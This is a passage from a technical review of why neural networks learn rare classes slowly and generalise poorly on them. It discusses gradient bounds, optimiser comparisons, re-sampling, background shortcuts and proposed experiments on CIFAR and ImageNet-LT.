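At $\hat\theta_1$ the majority gradient is zero, so the whole gradient comes from the minority and is at most $\tau$. Moving away from $\hat\theta_1$ creates an opposing majority gradient, which grows by at least $\delta$ per unit of distance. The two gradients cancel after a distance of about $\tau/\delta$, and the factor of 4 allows for changes in curvature along the way. Because $\tau$ shrinks with the minority's share of the data, the two solutions are closer together when the minority is rarer.

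The proof assumes that the minority part is small compared with the majority's curvature, that this curvature changes only gradually, and that the majority loss curves in every direction near its solutions. The last assumption is doubtful for large networks. A ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so with a few thousand training images, many parameter changes leave every output the same, and the loss is flat in those directions. Weight decay would add curvature, but Bachoc and colleagues trained without it, so their experiments illustrate the bound more than they test it.

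Molahasani, Greenspan and Etemad (2023) give a second proof, in *On the Relationship Between Continual Learning and Long-Tailed Recognition*, that allows for flat directions. It assumes only that the major-class loss rises at least as fast as the square of the distance from its nearest minimum. Ignoring the minor classes changes the loss by an amount proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio, so the distance is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at several ratios, and the measured distances were close to linear in $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

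The distance is short, but gradient descent covers it slowly because the gradients between the two solutions are tiny. If $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the whole loss, the gradient at a distance $r$ from $\hat\theta$ is at most $\Lambda r$. The distance therefore cannot shrink faster than exponentially, and cutting it to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its starting value takes at least

$$t \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

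In a one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.01, cutting the distance to the optimum to 1% of its starting value takes about 450 steps. This minimum number of steps hardly depends on how rare the minority class is, so it does not explain why rarer classes take longer to learn.

Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images of trucks and cars, about 3% of them cars. They trained first on the truck loss alone, which rewards only the answer "truck", and then on the full loss. Over 30 runs, moving from the first solution to the second took another 469 epochs on average, although the two sets of parameters differed by only 0.6% of their norm.

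That starting point is artificially bad. A ResNet-18 trained from ordinary random parameters reached 99% training accuracy overall after 100 epochs and 99% on the cars after 140. A run that first passed through a majority-only solution needed 600 epochs to reach 99% on the cars. Stopping at 99% overall is also risky, because cars were only 3% of the training images and the network could still mislabel a third of them.

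### How long one rare class takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues also reduced one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine at 5,000 images each. They counted how many epochs the whole training set and the small class each took to reach 90% training accuracy. The table gives the extra time the small class needed as a percentage of the time the whole set needed, so 100% means the small class took twice as long.

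| Network | Parameters | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450 | 275 | 166 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292 | 164 | 113 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157 | 86 | 68 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145 | 90 | 64 | 0 |

With 50 images, the ResNet-18's accuracy on the small class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. Even at 1,500 images, an imbalance ratio of only 3.3, the small class took about twice as long. Larger networks generally caught up sooner, but size was not the only factor. At 50 images, a VGG19 with 20 million parameters needed 280% extra time, slightly more than a SqueezeNet with 0.7 million. With a 99% threshold, the extra time at 50 images fell to between 34% and 70%, probably in large part because the whole set also takes much longer to reach 99%.

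Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. Their results support this advice for fitting the training images, since every network eventually fit the small class. But the table reports only training accuracy, so it cannot show whether networks also recognise late-learned classes badly in new images.

### Optimisers that shorten the delay

If the size of the major-class gradient causes the delay, an optimiser whose steps depend less on gradient size should shorten it. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, October 2026) compares several optimisers. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. Spectral descent, a simplified version of the newer Muon, treats a layer's weights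 as a matrix, splits the gradient into independent directions and moves equally far along each.

The optimiser in their analysis does not know which examples belong to the minority. It knows only that the minority's gradient is at most $\psi(\|\theta\| + D)$, where $\psi$ grows with the minority's share of the data and $D$ is a constant. While the total gradient is longer than this, no hidden minority can make a step of gradient descent raise the majority's loss. Gradient descent leaves this majority-favouring region when

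$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\| < \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

Until then, gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is at least $\psi^2 D^2$. If the loss starts $\Delta$ above its minimum, this phase can last no longer than $\Delta/(\psi^2 D^2)$. Sign descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, so its limit is $\Delta/(\psi D\sqrt{k})$, where $k$ is the typical number of non-zero entries. Spectral descent has a limit of the same form as sign descent. If the minority is ten times weaker, the limit is therefore a hundred times longer for gradient descent and ten times longer for the other two.

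These are upper limits on the time, and Lezane and colleagues point out that comparing them does not prove that sign or spectral descent leaves the region earlier on any given problem. They also measured the times directly in linear regression. Going by the limits, the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's should grow as $1/\psi$ there, but it grew as $1/\psi^{0.90}$ on one dataset and only as $1/\psi^{0.37}$ on another. Leaving the region also means only that some possible minority would begin to gain, and this need not be the actual minority.

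The image experiments followed Bachoc and colleagues' CIFAR set-up, with cars as the minority class. Each optimiser ran without momentum from three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the first 30 iterations.

| Optimiser | Minority | Majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 86.04 | 92.92 | 6.88 |
| AdamW | 91.82 | 95.45 | 3.63 |
| Muon | 96.48 | 98.39 | 1.91 |

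The network learned both groups faster with Muon and AdamW, and the minority group gained most. After iteration 40, accuracy on both groups reached 99%, so the choice of optimiser affected only how soon the network learned the cars.

Bachoc and colleagues' own AdamW runs look less favourable. With 50 images in the small class, the extra time for a ResNet-18 was 465%, compared with 292% for stochastic gradient descent. Both results can hold because extra time is measured relative to the time the whole set needed, which AdamW often shortened. A class can therefore catch up in fewer epochs and still have a higher percentage of extra time.

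Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on step-imbalanced CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on step-imbalanced CIFAR-100, both at an imbalance ratio of 20. Muon had higher test accuracy on the minor classes than two optimisers that rescale the gradient in other ways, and about the same accuracy on the major classes. Its lead was clearest early in training.

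They explain the lead with a linear model that has squared loss and unlimited data. Gradient descent learns class $c$ at a rate of $\mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2$, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the data, $\mu$ is the length of its average input and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. In their example with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rarest class takes 1.9 times as long as the most common to get within 10% of its final value. Spectral descent learns all three at the same speed, and the rarest finishes first because it has the shortest distance to cover. Both methods reach the same solution, so in this model the delay does no lasting harm.

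The delay may matter more when data is limited. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 samples from 20 classes of unequal size. With early stopping, spectral descent reached a higher class-balanced test accuracy than either of the other two methods did at any stopping point.

### Rare classes learned and then forgotten

A network could also learn the minor classes and then forget them. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026), argue that the major classes' gradients eventually pull the parameters away from a region that suits the minor ones. They measured "feature quality", which is high when classes lie far apart and the images of each class lie close together. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, with balanced contrastive learning, feature quality for the minor classes rose sharply, peaked at epoch 120 and then declined, while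 for the major classes it kept improving.

One study of plain training on long-tailed CIFAR-10 compared the direction of each class's gradient with that of the whole batch. The similarity stayed high for the two largest classes but declined after epoch 50 for the two smallest. This is indirect evidence of forgetting, because it shows only that the batch's updates suited those classes less well. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the network reached full training accuracy on its smallest class near the end of training, so it had not forgotten the training images. A late fall in feature quality could equally be due to over-fitting.

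Chen and colleagues' remedy is a better test. For each class, it stores the feature extractor's parameters from the epoch with the best feature quality. It then averages them over groups of similar classes and adds a penalty when training moves the parameters away from these averages. A second component looks for "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. "Few" means classes with fewer than 20 images.

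| Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.2 | 37.1 | 9.1 | 38.4 |
| Plain, with stored parameters | 71.1 | 41.2 | 9.3 | 42.1 |
| Plain, with both components | 71.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | 42.8 |
| Balanced contrastive | 67.2 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 51.9 |
| Balanced contrastive, with stored parameters | 67.4 | 53.8 | 33.2 | 52.4 |
| Balanced contrastive, with both components | 67.3 | 54.9 | 34.9 | 53.2 |

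Under plain training, a penalty that preserved the network's best parameters raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the rare classes and 5.9 points on the largest. If the network had learned the rare classes well and then forgotten them, the penalty should have helped those classes most. The features it preserved for them were probably not much better than the network's final ones. Forgetting may occur, but it seems to explain little of the 56-point gap between the largest and smallest classes.

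### Balanced batches, re-sampling and deliberate delay

Balanced batches, which act directly on the delay, removed the early minor-class drop every time in Francazi and colleagues' experiments and raised a small network's accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 by 26 points. In Ye and colleagues' ResNet-32, the same kind of batches, there called re-sampling, raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by more than 5 points on CIFAR-100. Molahasani and colleagues list another re-sampling method at 67.1% on long-tailed CIFAR-10, below their plain baseline's 69.8%.

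These results could mean that the delay only makes training longer. With ordinary batches, the ResNet-32 took about 19,000 updates to reach the accuracy that Francazi and colleagues' small network reached with balanced batches.

These results could also mean that the earlier start helped the minor classes, but that repeating their few images cancelled the benefit by making memorising easier. The gains from major feature weakening (MFW), which repeats no images, fit this explanation, although MFW also changes the last layer.

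The experiments cannot settle which reading is right, because the two groups used different networks and training recipes. Combining their results requires assuming that balanced batches also removed the early drop in the ResNet-32, which is likely given how consistently they did so elsewhere. If so, learning the minor classes earlier is not enough to improve a well-trained network's performance on new images. The late start could still have done harm, since the repeated images may have hidden a gain from starting earlier. A cleaner experiment would use balanced batches only for the first few epochs, until the drop has passed, and then switch to ordinary ones.

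Molahasani and colleagues delayed the minor classes on purpose, training a ResNet-32 on the major classes first and then on the minor ones. They used methods from continual learning, the study of how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the seven methods reached between 75.1% and 84.7% accuracy, all above the plain baseline.

A network can therefore learn the minor classes entirely after the major ones and still do better than one that trains on everything at once. As Molahasani and colleagues note, part of the gain must come from the second stage, which trains on the minor classes' own loss and so gives them far more weight than plain training does. The late start may still have done some harm that the extra weight made up for, but it did not prevent a good result.

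### What longer training does on new images

If rare classes only took longer to learn, more epochs should also close the gap in test accuracy between them and common classes. On ImageNet-LT, more epochs have tended to widen it. *Wrapped Cauchy Distributed Angular Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) compares 90 and 150 epochs for a ResNet-10 with a modified softmax, using five starting values of one of the method's parameters. In a typical pair of runs, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.9% on classes with many images and fell from 22.9% to 22.1% on classes with few. The common classes gained 0.9 to 1.8 points across the five pairs. The rare classes lost accuracy in all five, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, though each loss is small enough to be chance on its own.

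*Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023) reports a similar trend on the same dataset, with schedules of up to 400 epochs. The gap between training and test accuracy tended to widen as training went on, most of all for the rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) finds that fine-tuning a pretrained network for more than 20 epochs raises training accuracy without a matching rise in test accuracy. None of the three used plain training, so they show only how extra epochs affect networks that already have some help with the imbalance.

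Bachoc and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on US census records, with high-income women as a minority of about 3%. As they added trees, accuracy on the minority's training examples rose from 55% to 85%. Accuracy on new minority examples rose from 53% to 60% within the first 8 of 83 seconds of training and then stayed there. The minority caught up late on the training examples, as their theory predicts, but hardly any of the later progress carried over to new ones.

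The 500-epoch recipe's 8-point gain on long-tailed CIFAR-10 suggests that longer training may help when the images keep changing. But that recipe also changed the image distortions and the batch size, so how much of the gain came from the extra training is unknown.

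## Whether large gradients or the shortage of images cause the feature shift

Fifty images may be too few to show the variety of a rare class, and extra epochs only repeat the same images. If so, the network would give new images different features from the training images, whatever its gradients were. In *Procrustean Training*, Ye and colleagues argue instead that large gradients on minor-class images push the training features too far. In this section, "gradient imbalance" means that a single minor-class image has a larger feature gradient than a single major-class image.

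### What fifty images leave out

Suppose pictures of trucks come in 200 equally common looks, each a combination of angle, colour and setting. The chance that a new picture has a look missing from $n$ training images is $(1-1/200)^n$, which is 78% for 50 images, 8% for 500 and practically zero for 5,000. With 50 images, training moves their features to where the last layer can separate them from other classes, but it moves the features of new images there only to the extent that they resemble those 50. The average features of the training and test images can therefore differ even if no gradient is unusually large.

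In their feature-deviation paper, Ye and colleagues lean towards the shortage of images as the explanation. The paper's last revision, from 2022, came after *Procrustean Training*, yet in it they attribute the shift mainly to "training ConvNets end-to-end with few minor-class images". Elsewhere in the paper they blame training on class-imbalanced data, which is a different cause. Their balanced control removed both the shortage and the imbalance, so it cannot show which one caused the shift.

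There is a theoretical case that the shortage sets a limit no training method can beat. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, studied two classes whose examples are single numbers between 0 and 1, with a smooth distribution for each class and a balanced test set. They proved that for every learning method there is some pair of distributions on which its error exceeds the best possible error by at least

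$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the minor class. The size of the major class does not appear. With unlimited major-class examples, a learner knows exactly how common each value is in that class, but it must still compare this with a minor-class distribution that it knows only roughly.

At 50 images the bound is only 0.05 percentage points, so its form matters more than its size. It also describes the worst case, in which the major class gives no information about the minor one, whereas real image classes share edges and textures. Still, Chatterji and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, using training methods that already correct for imbalance. Adding minor-class images raised accuracy by about 6%, while adding major-class images raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it.

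### A model in which the order of learning leaves no trace

Mor and Carmon derived a formula for minor-class error that has no term for which class the network learns first. In their model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers that scatter around the centre of its class. The centres are at right angles to one another, and $s$ measures how far each stands out from the noise. Because $d$ is much larger than the number of images, a linear classifier can fit all the training data.

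In such a case, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the classifier that separates the training images by the widest margin. That classifier depends only on the data, so the order in which the classes are fitted and the size of the gradients during training don't affect the final test error.

For large $d$, and without bias terms, the weight vector of a class tends to the sum of its own training images minus the average of all the class sums. A class of 50 has a short sum and a class of 5,000 has a long one, so noise from major-class images dominates the minor-class weight vector. The chance that an image of class $y$ gets a higher score for class $k$ is then

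$$Q\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N_y}}{\sqrt{1+N_k/N_y}}\right)$$

where $N_y$ and $N_k$ are the two class sizes and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The table works this out for two classes with $s = 0.2$. The last column uses Mor and Carmon's formula for margin adjustment, which makes the classifier separate smaller classes by wider margins.

| Images in the class | Images in the other class | Error, plain training (%) | Error, adjusted margins (%) |
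|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 8.9 | below 0.01 |

Under plain training, adding images to the major class nearly triples the error of the minor class, which keeps its 50 images. The model therefore does not support a shortage of images as the only cause, since the size of the major class would then not matter. With adjusted margins, extra major-class images lower the minor-class error slightly, but never below 7.9%, a limit that depends only on the 50 minor-class images. In this model, a better classifier can undo the harm from imbalance, but only more minor-class images can reduce the remaining error.

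The features in this model are fixed, so it has no feature deviation. Mor and Carmon say that their analysis has no direct implications for how networks learn features. But it does establish that rare classes can do badly on new images without large gradients or late learning.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

If 50 images show too little of a class, a network may learn to rely on something those images happen to share, such as a setting. Two 2026 studies looked for this by examining which parts of a picture a network uses.

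Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 and another on its long-tailed version. For each image they computed a class activation map, which marks the regions that contribute most to the score of a given class. The two networks' maps agreed closely for the large classes but substantially less for the rare ones. In an example from another dataset, a network relied on the fish itself to recognise a tench, a common class, but on the surrounding sea to recognise a speedboat, a rare one. Wan and colleagues attribute this to rare classes having few images, which show similar settings. If the few pictures of speedboats all show open water, the water predicts the label as well as the boat does.

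A further measurement suggests that some of the disagreement on rare classes comes from their weights in the last layer, not only from the features. For rare-class images, the long-tailed network's map for the true class agreed less well with the balanced network's map than did its map for the major class it found most likely. The long-tailed network's two maps combine the same features of the same image and differ only in the class weights.

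*OFBD* separates the features of the object from those of its background. Compared with training on the full dataset, long-tailed training shifted the average background features of the rare classes further than those of the common ones. The study also tracked the share of the gradient that falls on the background,

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{background}}}{G_{\text{background}} + G_{\text{object}}}$$

where each $G$ adds up the absolute gradients over its regions. This share rose more under long-tailed training than under balanced training, especially for the rare classes. It is a measure of where in the picture the gradient acts, and a class could have a high share with small gradients.

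The remedy in *OFBD* keeps a region of each picture that shows the object, pastes parts of other pictures around it, and gives less weight to background features. The table shows its effect, in per cent, on plain training at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Test images | Plain training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100, common classes | 65.2 | 65.5 |
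| CIFAR-100, rare classes | 9.1 | 23.9 |

Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100 was in the medium and rare classes, as we would expect if misleading backgrounds hurt those classes most. *OFBD* concludes that a shortage of images is not enough to explain poor results on rare classes, partly because models in other research have learned useful features from very few images. But its remedy works by adding varied backgrounds, which small classes lack. The result is therefore evidence against the raw number of images as the cause, but it does little to rule out a lack of variety.

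Both studies compare a network trained on long-tailed data with one trained on the full dataset, which has many more images of each rare class. Like the balanced control for feature deviation, this comparison changes the shortage of images and the imbalance at once.

### More variety without rebalancing

Distorting the training images is the easiest way to add variety. Ye and colleagues tried a 500-epoch recipe that does this without correcting for class size. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under the standard recipe and then the stronger one.

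| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.2 → 91.1 | 85.1 → 89.5 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 54.6 → 60.4 |
| 100 | 71.1 → 79.1 | 65.3 → 71.6 | 40.1 → 45.9 | 39.9 → 41.1 |
| 200 | 65.6 → 70.9 | 60.0 → 63.4 | 35.9 → 41.5 | 38.7 → 40.4 |

The stronger recipe adds 8.0 points on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100. Training on the full dataset already gives 93.4%, so the recipe could add at most 6.6 points there, and it must therefore have closed some of the gap that long-tailed data causes. The smallest gains are on step-imbalanced CIFAR-100 at ratios of 100 and 200, where half the classes have five images or fewer. That fits the shortage explanation, since flipping and recolouring five images cannot show the objects from a new side.

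Image distortions leave much of the problem in place. On the CIFAR-10 step set at ratio 100, if the major classes reached 95% accuracy, the minor ones averaged about 48%. Class-dependent temperatures (CDT) still added 5.4 points to the stronger recipe on the long-tailed set and 8.1 on the step set, compared with 8.3 and 11.2 under the standard recipe. The stronger recipe therefore reduced the gain from CDT by roughly a third.

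This does not clearly favour the shortage of images over large gradients as the cause of the feature shift. Strong distortions also make the major classes harder to fit, which may narrow the gap in feature gradients, much as major feature weakening (MFW) does. Ye and colleagues report accuracy for this recipe but not feature deviation, so it is unknown whether the shift shrank.

In a 2023 study of training recipes, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found similar effects on CIFAR-100. Distortions helped the minor classes far more than the others, and the best distortions differed between balanced and imbalanced data. Small batches did better under strong imbalance, so the larger batches in Ye and colleagues' recipe are unlikely to explain its gains.

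On balanced data, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the ResNet. At an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy on the minor classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined, which Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attributed to over-fitting. Bachoc and colleagues found that larger networks generally caught up on a small class sooner. If late fitting caused over-fitting, larger networks should over-fit the minor classes less, but beyond 20 million parameters they seem to over-fit them more. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so this is only weak evidence against the gradient explanation.

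Since 2023, some work has moved from general distortions to targeted ones, such as the pasted backgrounds in *OFBD*, and other work has moved to networks pretrained on other data.

### Features from large pre-trained models

Pre-training lets a network learn from images beyond the imbalanced training set. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that starting from pre-trained parameters helped considerably more on imbalanced data than on balanced data, and that larger pre-training sets helped more. This is what we would expect if the shortage of images causes the feature shift, but it is also consistent with large gradients being the cause. If the pre-trained features already separate the classes, few minor-class images start out misclassified, so few get large gradients.

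Experiments with frozen pre-trained features cannot distinguish the two explanations. The extractor pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet showed no trend in deviation, but neither explanation predicts a shift there, because no gradient had moved the frozen features and the extractor had never trained on the 50 images. Fine-tuning is more informative because the features change, but recent work on it reports accuracy rather than the distance between training and test features. Mor and Carmon, for instance, fine-tuned all of CLIP on imbalanced CIFAR-10 and measured test error on the worst class.

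Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 816,495 camera-trap pictures of 48 kinds of animal. They used ordinary cross-entropy and a learning rate that dropped when progress stalled. The model reached 99.2% accuracy on the less common species in a random tenth of the pictures, but 48.3% on a separate collection whose nine species all belong to the less common group.

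This probably has a different cause from the feature shift, though it looks like an extreme case of it. Camera traps take bursts of nearly identical frames, and a random split can put frames from one burst into both the training and test sets, which inflates the 99.2%. The separate collection comes from other cameras and places, so its images differ in kind from the training images, whereas the shift on CIFAR appears between training and test images from the same source. Whether fine-tuned large models still show that shift is an open question.

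### What each explanation predicts

The best evidence that large gradients cause the shift is that MFW lowered both the feature gradients and the deviation of the smallest class, although that class kept the same 50 images. If the shortage alone determined the size of the shift, the deviation should not have changed. Ye and colleagues conclude that exaggerated gradients "likely" cause the deviation.

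Re-weighting is a test in the opposite direction because it enlarges gradients, although Ye and colleagues did not present it as a test. For the same network parameters, multiplying an image's loss by ten also multiplies its feature gradient by ten. If large gradients drive the shift, the extra weight that Ye and colleagues gave the smallest class should have clearly enlarged it. Under both re-weighting and balanced batches, the deviation stayed the same or grew, which does not clearly support either explanation. A heavier weight also moves minor-class images to the correct side of the boundary sooner, after which their gradients shrink.

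The results with balanced batches are harder to explain by gradients. Balanced batches probably removed most of the early under-fitting, as they did in Francazi and colleagues' networks, so the deviation should also have fallen if large gradients caused it.

| Change to training | If shortage is the cause, minor-class deviation should | If large gradients are the cause, it should | What happened |
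|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the major-class features, same images | Stay the same | Fall | It fell |
| Use balanced batches, same images | Stay the same, or rise if the network memorises repeated images | Fall | It did not fall, and may have risen |
| Add variety to the minor-class pictures | Fall | Change little, unless the gradients shrink too | Accuracy rose, with no measurement of deviation |
| Cut every major class to 50 images | Stay about the same | Fall | No measurement of deviation |

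The first two rows support opposite conclusions. Neither isolates a single cause, because MFW also alters the last layer and balanced batches repeat the rare images many times. The last row is the cleanest comparison.

### The experiment that would separate them

The direct test would be to train on the same 50 images of a class twice, once with 50 images in each of the other classes and once with 5,000. No published study appears to have measured feature deviation in both settings, but several have compared accuracy.

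The closest test is an experiment by Fang and colleagues with five or six images per minor class. Minor-class accuracy sometimes fell below 10% when the other classes were 1,000 times larger. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so a lack of images cannot explain a lower result. Something about the major classes must have drawn predictions away from the minor ones. However, the weight vectors of the minor classes may merge at such a high ratio, in which case the last layer could account for the whole effect.

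Two older studies reached similar conclusions at less extreme class sizes. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) reports that discarding major-class images until all classes were equally small sometimes gave better accuracy than plain training on all the images. The rare classes had the same images either way, so in those cases the imbalance itself did harm. *Weak-supervision for Deep Representation Learning under Class Imbalance* (2018) removed images from four classes and found that recall on those classes was significantly worse than with a smaller but balanced set. The network was pre-trained on balanced data, and the study notes that the difference is much larger when all the parameters are learned from imbalanced data.

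Accuracy cannot show which explanation is right, because it mixes the bias of the last layer with the quality of the features. A better experiment would start from step-imbalanced CIFAR-10, with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50, and measure the deviation of the five small classes. Comparing this with a balanced set that keeps the same 250 small-class images and cuts the large classes to 50 each would not isolate the effect of gradients, because the training set would also shrink from 25,250 images to 500. A network trained on 500 images will learn poor features for every class, so its deviation could be high for that reason alone.

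A third training set would deal with this. It would keep the five small classes unchanged and add 500 other classes of 50 images each, taken from a larger collection and shrunk to the same size. The total would again be 25,250 images, and all classes would be equally large. Networks can spread their features differently, so the experimenter should divide each deviation by the typical distance between class averages before comparing.

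If the features of the small classes shifted equally far in the step set and in the set of 505 small classes, the shortage of images would be enough to explain the shift. If they shifted further in the step set, imbalance would account for the difference. They might also shift less in the step set, if 5,000 images each of a few classes teach better general features than 50 images each of many. MFW would then need another explanation, such as the noise it adds.

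A larger shift in the step set would still not prove that gradients are responsible. An experimenter could test that by keeping the images, labels and class sizes the same and multiplying the gradient that each minor-class image sends into the feature extractor by a fixed factor, say a tenth, one or ten. The last layer would receive its ordinary gradient, and each run would continue until the network fitted the minor-class images equally well. If deviation rose with the factor, that would support Ye and colleagues. A flat result would suggest that major classes harm minor classes in some other way, perhaps by fixing most of the features early and leaving the minor classes to rely on whatever cues remain. However, a run with small gradients needs more steps to reach the same fit, so a flat result could also mean that deviation depends on the total gradient the features receive, not on the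 size of each step.
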